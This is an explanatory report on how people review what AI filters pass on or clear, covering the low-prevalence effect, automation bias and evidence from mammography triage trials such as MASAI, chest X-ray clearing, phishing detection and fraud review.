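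In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 members of the public and four AI models to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones, using the same images for both groups. Human and AI errors were largely uncorrelated across all the images, which is encouraging for a system that uses both. But on images from one of the best generators, the models detected an average of 5.9% of the fakes, and people did no better than chance. A filter built on these models would have cleared nearly all of those fakes, and a human reviewer checking the cleared images could only have guessed. The four models' errors were strongly correlated with one another, so a second model would have been a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

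An AI can also learn to miss rare targets from the people who label its training data. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. At 10% prevalence, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Companies that buy labels often combine several people's answers by majority vote, but here that slightly increased the misses, because a majority is usually wrong when the typical voter is wrong more than half the time. A model trained on such labels would learn to call many of the cancerous cells healthy, and a person checking the images it cleared would be inclined to agree.

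This kind of shared error is also hard to measure. Thomas and colleagues counted a comment as a violation if human raters had called it one, so their 95.1% leaves out any violation the raters missed. The researchers also reviewed 100 disagreements about hate speech themselves, siding with the model in 49 and with the raters in 43. Such a review can reveal human errors, but it can't find violations that both the model and the raters missed, because those produce no disagreement.

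### Rare types in the cleared pile

The targets an AI misses may also belong to types it has rarely or never encountered. Suppose five of the 100 targets are of a new type that the AI always misses, and it also misses five of the other 95. The new type then makes up 5% of all targets but half of those in the cleared pile. A reader of that pile would still see a target of the new type only about once in 1,800 items. Players of the baggage-screening game usually missed items that rare.

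Network security gives a reason to expect this pattern. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, explain that many detection systems compare network activity with the signatures of known attacks, so a slight change to an attack's code can get it through. People must then look for the new version until someone updates the software. Unlike tumours, which do not adapt to the scanner, attackers have a reason to keep making such changes.

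A higher detection rate on familiar types may not help. The benefit-payment simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* included errors that the AI could not detect from the available information, and these remained even when the simulated AI flagged every error it could detect.

### Evidence from email

Sawyer and Hancock's experiment is the most direct test of what happens when automatic filtering makes malicious messages rare. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, as detection did in the baggage game. But according to *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, the experiment had only 33 participants, all students. If the researchers divided them evenly among the three attack rates, the result at 1% comes from about 11 people and 33 attacks.

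In the master's thesis *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to reproduce the effect with real emails and a larger set of messages. Phishing emails made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the messages, depending on the group. Miss rates, criteria and discriminability did not differ significantly between the groups. This result makes the size of the effect in email quite uncertain, but it does not show that the effect is absent, since a study with few attacks at the lowest rate could easily miss it.

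Sawyer and Hancock also suggest that attackers could exploit the effect by keeping attacks rare. This would seldom help an attacker who wants as many victims as possible. Someone who sends a tenth as many messages gains victims only if the success rate rises more than tenfold, which is impossible if recipients already fall for more than 10% of the messages. Keeping attacks rare makes more sense for an attacker who needs only one success and spends a long time preparing each message.

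The pace of work may determine how much rarity matters. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer and colleagues had 24 people watch a changing list of internet addresses for 40 minutes and report certain matches. The list changed 8 or 16 times a minute, and a match appeared in 5% or 20% of the changes.

| Matches detected | 5% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 changes a minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 changes a minute | 56% | 77% |

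Rarity made no visible difference at the slow pace and a large one at the fast pace. Each cell had only six people, and the interaction between pace and rarity narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the result is only suggestive. If the interaction is real, it favours having people review the flagged pile. In the 10,000-item example, reviewing only that pile raises prevalence and, with the same staffing, gives people more than nine times as long for each item. Reviewing only the cleared pile removes 90% of the targets but reduces the reading by only 11%.

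### Missing evidence from moderation and fraud review

Recent work on content moderation and fraud has measured filters much more thoroughly than the people who review what the filters pass on. The Google test ran in shadow mode, so the model's decisions had no effect and raters still received every item. It therefore shows how prevalence would have changed, but not how raters would have responded. The money-mule study reports how many alerts were genuine, but not how many genuine alerts the analysts dismissed.

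*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, illustrates the gap. Its designers had to assume how often human analysts would stop a flagged fraudulent payment, and they chose 85% for payments from hijacked accounts but only 55% for those a fraudster had persuaded the customer to make. Neither figure changes with prevalence, so an analyst in the simulation is equally accurate whether one alert in two is fraudulent or one in a thousand. A company could test whether this is true of real analysts by recording their decisions on known cases before and after it introduces a filter. Hospitals have come closer to doing this, in trials where AI removes low-risk scans from radiologists' lists.

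## What happened when AI removed low-risk scans from radiologists' lists?

In a Spanish trial, an AI system cleared almost two thirds of mammograms, and the radiologists who read the rest found more cancers than radiologists who read every mammogram. They also recalled more healthy women for tests. Both changes fit the low-prevalence effect, because the AI made cancer more common among the mammograms the radiologists read. But the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, which could have had the same result. Most such studies change the prevalence and add the marks at the same time, so they cannot show how much each contributed.

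### A reading list in which half the women had cancer

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied a set of exams that included far more cancer than ordinary screening would. The 758 mammograms came from routine screening at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy. Three breast radiologists followed the usual Swedish procedure, in which two people read each exam and a discussion settles any case that either of them flags. At least six weeks later, they read the same exams again with a score and image marks from a commercial AI system. The researchers compared both sessions with the hospital radiologists' original screening decisions.

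| | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared | Discriminability (d′), calculated | Criterion (c), calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Test without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.22 |
| Test with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.63 |

Without AI, the test readers detected 307 of the 379 cancers, compared with 232 at the original screening. They also recalled 124 of the 379 healthy women, compared with six originally. Nobody had told them how many of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed that cancer was common and subconsciously became more willing to flag an exam. That fits laboratory evidence that people learn prevalence from experience.

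The large change in criterion supports this explanation, but readers were also much worse at telling women with cancer from healthy women, which a change in criterion cannot explain. If d′ had stayed at 2.4, readers who detected 81% of the cancers would have recalled about 6% of the healthy women, but they recalled 33%.

One likely reason is that the test readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison and knew nothing about the women's symptoms or previous biopsies. An earlier image can show that an odd-looking patch has been there for years, so readers without one have more reason to suspect harmless tissue. The test readers were also different people from the original readers, and nobody had to return to the hospital because of their false alarms.

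The mammography study by Evans and colleagues also found a looser criterion when half the cases were cancers, but its d′ was higher in the laboratory than in the clinic. Whether d′ rises or falls probably depends on what information the readers had.

The comparison between the two test sessions better isolates the effect of the AI's advice, because half of the women had cancer in each session. With the advice, readers became stricter about flagging and d′ rose. They detected 16 cancers they had missed without AI but missed 39 they had detected without it. In the two reading positions combined, individual readers withdrew 168 flags after seeing the AI's output, including 57 on women with cancer, and added six.

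The AI's threshold explains this pattern. An earlier study had matched it to radiologists' false alarm rate in ordinary screening, where nearly everyone is healthy. The AI's advice therefore moved readers back towards a criterion suited to rare cancers, after this list had moved them away from it. Practice may also have contributed, because the session with AI always came second. A hospital that filters its scans could see the same conflict if it keeps an alert threshold designed for unfiltered ones.

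### A trial in which nobody read the low-risk exams

A filter for breast screening raises prevalence far less than this test did. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one on 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. An AI system called Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. The AI strategy classed exams that scored 1 to 7 as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. Two radiologists also read every exam without AI, so the trial compared both strategies on the same women.

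OncoDaily's summary of the trial, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, gives the counts needed to work out what each strategy found in each group of scans.

| | Ordinary double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found in the 11,384 exams the AI passed on | 187 | 228 |
| Cancers found in the 19,917 exams the AI cleared | 11 | 0 |
| All cancers found | 198 | 228 |
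| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers with 64% fewer readings. Its recall rate was 15% higher in relative terms, so it did not meet the trial's requirement that the rate be no more than 5% worse. About 13% of the women recalled under each strategy had cancer, so the additional recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones.

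Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers, a prevalence of 0.8%. The AI's sorting raised this to 2.1% among the scans that people read and lowered it to 0.06%, or about one in 1,800, among the scans it cleared. Any cancers that both strategies missed would add to these figures. The trial cannot show which strategy would have led to fewer interval cancers (those found between screenings) because doctors followed up suspicious findings from either one.

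Radiologists using the AI strategy clearly behaved differently with the exams they did read. They found 22% more cancers in those exams than the ordinary readers had, and they wrongly recalled about 13% of the healthy women. The ordinary readers wrongly recalled at most 12% of the same women. Their true rate must have been lower, because the 12% figure assumes that all their false alarms were in this group, and some must have been among the 19,917 exams that the AI cleared.

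Higher prevalence could explain both changes by loosening the criterion. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2.5 would lower its criterion by about 0.4 when prevalence rose from 0.8% to 2.1%. If it had been detecting 70% of cancers, it would then detect 82%, a relative increase of 17%. Prevalence alone could therefore explain much of the 22% gain if radiologists adjusted as fully as the ideal observer. Marks that drew their attention to overlooked cancers could explain it equally well.

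The results for the two types of imaging in the trial weakly suggest that higher prevalence does not fully explain the improvement. About 45% of the women had digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a stack of thin slices from X-rays taken at several angles, and the others had ordinary digital mammograms. The AI cleared a similar share of each, so prevalence should have risen by a similar amount in both groups. But only the women with ordinary mammograms had noticeably more cancers detected (1.6 more per 1,000) and more recalls.

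The clue is weaker than it looks, though, because nine of the 11 cancers that the AI cleared were in tomosynthesis exams. To keep the total steady, radiologists must have found about nine more cancers in the remaining tomosynthesis exams. The number of recalls also held steady, although nobody read two thirds of the exams. Radiologists probably became more willing to recall women after tomosynthesis, but the change was smaller.

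### The cancers in the unread pile

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares the 11 cancers missed "when using Transpara", which ScreenPoint sells, with 54 missed without AI. This comparison is too favourable to Transpara because it counts only the cancers that the AI cleared. Radiologists missed or dismissed another 13 despite the AI's support, so the AI strategy missed 24 cancers that ordinary readers found. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

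ScreenPoint Medical also reports that, for ten of the 11 cancers the AI missed (91%), only one of the two ordinary readers had noticed the cancer. On average, each reader therefore missed at least 45% of the 11. These cancers were hard to see. Rarity in the cleared pile cannot explain the misses, because the readers were working through the full, unfiltered list. A radiologist assigned only the cleared pile would face the same hard cancers at a much lower prevalence, and would probably miss more of them.

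Checking those scans would also be slow. The ordinary readers needed 39,834 readings to find the 11 cancers, or about one cancer per 3,600. At a minute per reading, that is about 60 hours for each cancer.

Leaving the scans the AI clears unread creates a different problem, because nobody would notice if it began to miss more cancers after a change of scanner or a software update. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, call for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before any clinic adopts this arrangement. ScreenPoint acknowledged in March 2026 that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covered autonomous use.

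### MASAI

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used the same version of Transpara more cautiously, with a radiologist still reading every exam. Software randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read each exam with a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read each exam with a score of 10. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's list to work on.

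*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trial tried to exploit the effect of prevalence by showing radiologists each exam's risk score before they read the exam. The researchers hoped this would create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and more inclined to recall women with high ones.

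The scores separated the women sharply by risk. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which exams with a score of 10 contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening. Only 7% of MASAI's exams received that score. If they contained the same share of MASAI's cancers, radiologists found cancer in about 8% of them and in fewer than one in 1,000 of the other exams.

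With AI support, radiologists found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and made 44% fewer readings. The false alarm rate barely differed, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which also count interval cancers. These are the best available measure of what screening missed, although some grow too quickly to have been visible.

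| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the result does rule out a large increase in interval cancers, even though most women's mammograms had one reader instead of two. The increase in cancer detection was statistically significant.

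Radiologists who use different criteria for different piles can improve their overall accuracy even if they are no better at judging an image. A higher detection rate with no more false alarms may therefore come from changes in criterion rather than better discriminability. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 700 have a detectable cancer. The AI places 600 of these cancers in a high-risk pile of 7,000 exams, and radiologists have a d′ of 2.8 in both piles. The table compares using one criterion for all exams with using a looser one for the high-risk pile and a stricter one for the rest.

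| | Cancers found, one criterion | Cancers found, two criteria | False alarms, one criterion | False alarms, two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk pile | 441 | 551 | 96 | 512 |
| All other exams | 74 | 68 | 1,394 | 929 |
| Total | 515 | 619 | 1,490 | 1,441 |

With two criteria, detection rises from 74% to 88%. Total false alarms fall slightly because the increase in the small high-risk pile is less than the decrease in the much larger low-risk pile. This example exaggerates the benefit, because healthy tissue that looks suspicious to an AI often looks suspicious to a radiologist too, which would lower d′ in the high-risk pile. Still, the gain is about twice that in MASAI, so the beneficial bias could in principle explain much of what the trial found.

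MASAI cannot isolate the effect of separating out low-risk scans, because AI-supported screening also differed from ordinary screening in other ways. The AI marked suspicious areas on exams with scores of 8 to 10, and radiologists turned these marks on after an initial look. Most exams were read by one radiologist instead of two. The researchers also told radiologists to recall anyone in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists recalled only 39% of these women, so they were not simply following the AI.

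The benefit may also have grown with experience. When about 80,000 women had been screened, radiologists had found 20% more cancers per 1,000 women with AI support than without it, and by the end of the trial the figure was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became used to the AI and trusted it more as follow-up tests confirmed cancers it had flagged. Radiologists would also have improved this way if they were gradually learning how common cancer was in each pile. The increase could also be due to chance, because the last quarter of the trial included only 153 of the 600 cancers.

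### Second readings in France and normal chest X-rays

In France, a radiologist already filters mammograms for a second reader, who reviews those the first considered normal or benign. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that Benoît Mesurolle and colleagues simulated an AI system that would remove low-risk mammograms from the second reader's list. Across 55,589 past exams, it would have eliminated 77% of the second readings.

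Murphy reports 183 additional recalls, 12 of which led to a cancer diagnosis. Murphy attributes them to the AI, but they more likely came from the second readers, because the study's registry entry, reproduced by MedPath, describes a search for exams that could safely skip the second reading. If so, second readers found 12 cancers that first readers had missed, and the AI would have removed one of those 12 from the second readers' list.

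The second reader finds cancer in only about one in 4,600 exams. The AI would raise that almost fourfold, to about one in 1,200. Prevalence would still be below 0.1%, and hardly any laboratory experiments have tested people at prevalence that low.

Like the Google test of content moderation, this simulation cannot show how people would respond to the change, because the second readers made their decisions while working through the full list. If the low-prevalence effect applies, with the low-risk scans removed they would find some cancers they originally missed and also recall more healthy women. The simulation also leaves out any influence from AI marks, since the original readers never saw them.

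Research on chest X-rays has the same gap. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of AI systems designed to clear normal films so that no radiologist has to read them. The systems cleared between 15% and 99.8% of films, but the one with the highest figure also cleared a third of the abnormal films.

At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, an AI system cleared 71.5% of 1.3 million films. The prevalence of abnormal films rose from 1.5% overall to 5.1% among those it did not clear, and about one cleared film in 1,250 was abnormal. These figures measure the AI's accuracy, and the review does not report whether radiologists read the remaining films differently.

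Only two of the 11 studies were prospective. In the larger one, also led by Vasilev, the AI cleared 55% of about 576,000 films under real working conditions, and 290 of the cleared films were abnormal. The review reports no false alarms for this system, which would mean that 45% of the people examined had an abnormality, although elsewhere it gives the usual prevalence as 1% to 20%. The researchers probably counted every film that the AI passed on as abnormal. If so, the study cannot show how common abnormalities were among the films left for radiologists.

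### A design that could separate prevalence from marks

The Spanish trial could have largely separated the effect of higher cancer prevalence from the effect of the AI's marks with only one more set of readings. Two more radiologists could have read the 11,384 exams that the AI passed on, without seeing its scores or marks. Their results would have differed from the ordinary readers' mainly because cancer was more common on their list, and from the AI-supported readers' mainly because they had no marks. The extra 22,768 readings would have brought the trial's total to about 108,000.

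These readings would have to count towards real recall decisions, unlike those in a laboratory test. The researchers would also need to decide whether to tell readers that an AI had removed the low-risk exams, because readers who knew could adjust at once. Otherwise, they would have to learn the new prevalence from experience, which could take months when 98% of the exams still show no cancer.

Researchers could answer part of the question more easily with MASAI's existing data. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, said her team is running the same AI on the mammograms of women who had ordinary double reading. The team can then compare how radiologists handled low-risk and high-risk exams with and without AI support.

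The exams with scores of 1 to 7 would be especially informative, because the AI put no marks on them. The team could compare the single reader in the AI-supported group with the first reader in the other group, so that neither group had the advantage of a second reader. If radiologists recalled fewer healthy women in the AI-supported group, the cause would probably be the low scores or the rarity of cancer on that list. There may be too few cancers in this range to tell whether radiologists also missed more of them. If the AI placed the same share of cancers in this range as it did in Spain, radiologists found only about 11 to 15 there in each group.

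## Do people search less where the AI has marked nothing?

People are often more likely to miss a target when a usually reliable AI has failed to mark it than when they search without AI. In one study, experienced mammogram readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI that had missed them. Laboratory volunteers also spend less time searching when they have a reliable aid. But the mammogram readers' eye movements changed only slightly, so a shorter search probably isn't the whole explanation.

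In these studies, the reviewer still sees every item, and the AI draws a box or circle around anything suspicious. Overall prevalence stays the same, but the marks divide the items into two groups with very different prevalences. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) showed volunteers 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. A simulated aid marked 80 of the cancerous images, 20 of them in the wrong place, and 225 of the 900 healthy ones. Prevalence was therefore 26% among the marked images and 3% among the unmarked ones. Anyone who learned this would have reason to treat an unmarked image like an item from a low-prevalence list, by raising their criterion and lowering their quitting threshold.

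The effect could be large. If an AI marks 90% of targets and 10% of clean items, the absence of a mark lowers the odds of a target as much as a fall in prevalence from 50% to 10% would. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2.5 would miss 11% of targets at 50% prevalence and 36% at 10%.

### Cancers that the AI failed to mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they examined the same mammograms with a commercial AI made by Lunit, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

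| Median across readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Share cleared of the 14 healthy cases the AI marked | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second on the cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |

A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers the AI missed when working unaided, but only five or six with the AI. The results for healthy cases are more surprising. The AI had marked something in each of them, yet readers were less likely to recall the woman when they used it, perhaps because a mark with a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI's marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged it without AI, and only two did with AI.

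Readers flagged less in both groups of cases, as they would with a stricter criterion. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found the same thing when they gave radiologists AI advice on a list with many cancers. Taib and colleagues emphasized reduced search more. In a passage quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), they attribute the undetected cancers to less search effort and fewer eye fixations where the AI had failed to highlight the right area.

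The change in eye movements was small, though. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no marks, which at the rates in the table gives about 11 fixations instead of 12. One fewer fixation could matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but it seems unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Readers also always used the AI in the second session, so the design cannot fully separate its effect from the effect of having seen the cases before.

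Cancers that the AI had missed made up 23% of the cases in the test set, a far higher share than a clinic would see. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled studies of AI on real screening mammograms, covering 447,676 examinations, and found that the proportion of false negatives was between 0.02% and 0.12%, depending on the AI's threshold.

This does not necessarily mean that the test exaggerated the AI's influence on readers for each cancer it missed. The AI detected 65% of the cancers in the test set but also marked 70% of the healthy cases, which is no better than guessing, so readers had no reason to learn to trust it during the test. Hall also reports that they had little experience of reading with AI. In a clinic, where an AI is nearly always right when it marks nothing, readers might come to trust it more and miss an even larger share of the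 cancers it fails to mark.

However, far fewer cancers would go unmarked. Suppose that 100,000 women attend screening, 700 have a detectable cancer, and the AI marks 600 of those cancers. If readers' detection of the other 100 falls from 71% to 39%, they miss 32 more cancers. The AI's marks make up for this loss if they help readers find 32 more of the 600 marked cancers, an improvement of just over five percentage points.

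An AI can increase the total number of cancers found while making people more likely to miss the ones it overlooks. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* contrasts the results from Taib and colleagues with a study published a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. The results are compatible because those from Taib and colleagues cover only the cases that the AI got wrong, while the later study's cover overall performance.

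Searching less can be part of the benefit of AI support. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and were more accurate overall. According to Technology Networks, 12 radiologists examined 150 cases, half of which included cancer. Looking less at the rest of the breast avoids wasted time when the AI has marked the right place, but a cancer the AI misses is in the tissue that now gets less attention.

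Experience offers some protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories of suspicion. A simulated AI suggested the right category for the first ten, which established its credibility, and the wrong one for 12 of the next 40. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI gave explicit wrong answers, which may influence people more than a missing mark does.

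### Computer marks in searches for rare cancers

Computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, was in use long before current AI. Kunar notes that annual spending on CAD reached an estimated $400 million, but that clinical studies found little improvement in cancer detection. This may be because readers miss more of the cancers that CAD leaves unmarked, which would offset much of the gain from those it marks.

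Kunar, Watson and colleagues tested this idea, which they call the overreliance hypothesis, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017). They trained volunteers to recognise cancers inserted into real mammograms, then added simulated CAD marks. Volunteers missed fewer cancers when a mark was in the right place, but missed a large proportion when the mark was in the wrong place or absent. In further experiments, volunteers searched for a range of cancerous and benign masses. Wrong marks increased false alarms as well as misses, and volunteers were more likely to misidentify a mass outside the mark.

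With CAD, volunteers searching for a range of masses no longer missed more of them at low prevalence than at high prevalence. Perhaps they judged how likely a target was from the marks instead of from overall prevalence. If so, expectations still affected what they missed, but their misses depended more on whether CAD had marked the target.

### How reliable cues lead people to stop early

*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) examined how the reliability of an aid affects the quitting threshold. The 163 participants searched for a T among Ls, with the letters partly hidden by visual noise that resembled breast tissue. One display in three contained a T. One group saw no cues. The other two groups saw a red circle around one letter in every display with a T and in half of the displays without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded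 it 75% of the time for the group with reliable cues and 25% of the time for the group with unreliable cues.

| | No cues | Unreliable cues | Reliable cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found when the circle was on the target | – | 84% | 89% |
| Targets found when the circle was on another letter | – | 62% | 42% |
| All targets found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Time to answer "absent", circle present | – | 4.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
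| Time to answer "absent", no circle | 4.4 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Participants with reliable cues found 26 percentage points more of the circled targets than participants without cues, but 21 points fewer of the uncircled ones. The cues still helped overall because three times as many targets were circled as uncircled. With the same gain and loss, an aid would do more harm than good only if it marked fewer than 45% of the targets. But people relied less on a poor aid. When the circle was usually wrong, they found about as many of the uncircled targets as people without cues did.

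It makes sense that people with reliable cues stopped searching sooner after a wrong circle, because they had less reason to continue. The chance of a T was 33% before anything appeared on the screen. If the circled letter turned out to be an L, the design of the experiment implies that the chance of a T elsewhere fell to 20% in the reliable condition but rose to 43% in the unreliable one. The participants estimated it at 23% and 37%, so they had roughly learned the pattern, even though nobody had told them how accurate the cues were.

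The group with reliable cues also gave up about 19% sooner than the group without cues on displays that had no circle. These displays are the closest equivalent to an image that an AI has left unmarked. None of them contained a target, so the experiment cannot show how many targets people would have missed by stopping early. The participants did not fully realise that these displays never contained a target. They thought that 18% of them contained a T, compared with the true rate of one in three across all displays.

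Whether people search less after a wrong mark or after no mark seems to depend on how likely a target is in each case. Moher and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Russell and Kunar in which most of the data came from displays with 2% prevalence. In that experiment, people answered "absent" sooner when there was no cue than when a cue marked the wrong item. A mark was probably enough to make them search a little longer in a task where they rarely found a target.

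All of these participants were untrained volunteers searching for letters, and missing a T had no consequences. In medicine, cancers that are hard for both the AI and the radiologist to detect would add to the misses caused by stopping the search early.

### Changing when and how the AI gives its opinion

Kunar compared three ways of presenting marks in searches where 10% of mammograms contained a cancer. In the first experiment, 20 volunteers either saw the marks immediately or could ask for them after an initial look. When the marks were optional, volunteers asked for them on only 34% of the images, so an aid that people have to request may have little effect.

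In the second experiment, the marks appeared either with the image or after the volunteer had searched it. Volunteers missed fewer cancers when they searched first, without making more false alarms. They had to form their own judgment before the marks could draw their attention, but they could still use the marks to correct it. US regulators already required radiologists to read in this order when they used CAD.

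Delaying the marks does not entirely solve the problem, because people who know that marks are coming may search less carefully at first. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people with CAD examined less of the image before the marks appeared than people without CAD did. They may have been relying on the marks to catch what they missed.

Delaying the AI's advice made little difference in a study by Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it first. When they saw it after their initial reading, they changed a correct judgment to match it in 61 of 180 cases (34%). Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI's output, made more difference, reducing both rates by about half.

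Strong instructions can also help. Moher and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunar and Watson in which telling people to ignore the marks reduced both the misses and the false alarms that wrong marks caused. Some overreliance remained, probably because a bright red box is hard to ignore. In related experiments, a mild warning that CAD could be wrong had no effect, but a stronger one reduced overreliance and preserved the benefit of correct marks.

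The effect also occurs when the AI gives a short written message instead of drawing a box. In later experiments at the University of Warwick, where Kunar works, 152 students each searched 300 mammograms. The simulated AI flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, and students missed more of the cancers it had not flagged. Changing "cancer present" to "cancer likely" made no significant difference to misses overall. Students missed more cancers when every image carried a message, including "cancer absent" or "cancer not likely", than when messages appeared only on suspected cancers.

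That result suggests that an AI should leave an image blank instead of declaring it clear. The evidence is limited because different students saw each version. No student worked without an AI, so the experiments also cannot show how much of the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers arose because flags helped rather than because their absence hurt.

### When people learn to discount the AI's flags

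At low prevalence, most flags are wrong even if the AI is good. In the example with 100,000 women, the AI correctly marks 600 cancers. If it also flags 11% of the healthy women, close to the pooled rate for a high threshold in the review of screening studies, it produces about 11,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 19 is correct. A reader who has correctly dismissed 18 flags in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

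Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, a large Swedish trial, seem to have been more sceptical of the AI than of one another. The AI and human readers each examined mammograms from nearly 55,000 women and flagged the suspicious ones, and a group of radiologists then discussed whom to recall. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that they were up to three times as likely to trust a human's opinion as the AI's. But Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that, among the women recalled, cancer was more common in those flagged by the AI than in those flagged by a radiologist.

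The most natural explanation is that the group demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. They were not necessarily wrong to do so, since they may have recalled the women with obvious cancers and correctly dismissed thousands of weak flags. To find out whether the group was too sceptical, researchers would need to know how many of the women whose flags were dismissed later turned out to have cancer.

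Scepticism also has benefits. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that, after a wrong first opinion, second readers' odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high when the opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person. But they also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

The same readers can doubt an AI's flags without doubting its failures to flag. One likely reason is that flags take less work to check. A reader can check a flag by examining one spot, but checking that the AI was right to mark nothing requires searching the whole image, which the AI seems to have made unnecessary.

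### A second-reader AI at different prevalences

Wolfe's laboratory has directly tested how prevalence changes the value of an AI's advice. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example* describes the design. Observers judge whether an array of coloured shapes is "bad" or "not bad" according to which colour predominates. A simulated AI with a d′ of 2.2 acts as a second reader. Observers see its judgement only when it differs from their own, and they can then change their answer or keep it.

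In two earlier experiments, observers did better with this AI than without it when half of the cases were bad, but significantly worse when only 10% were bad. The registered experiment (NCT05272189) followed this up by testing 12 observers, who received feedback on their answers, at prevalences of 10%, 33%, 67% and 90%. The researchers predicted that the AI would be less useful at low prevalence because fewer of its objections would be correct.

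The team posted results to the US trial registry on 20 January 2026, according to the listing for Syfrah (2022), but does not appear to have published them in a journal. The registration gives the direction of the two earlier results but not their size.

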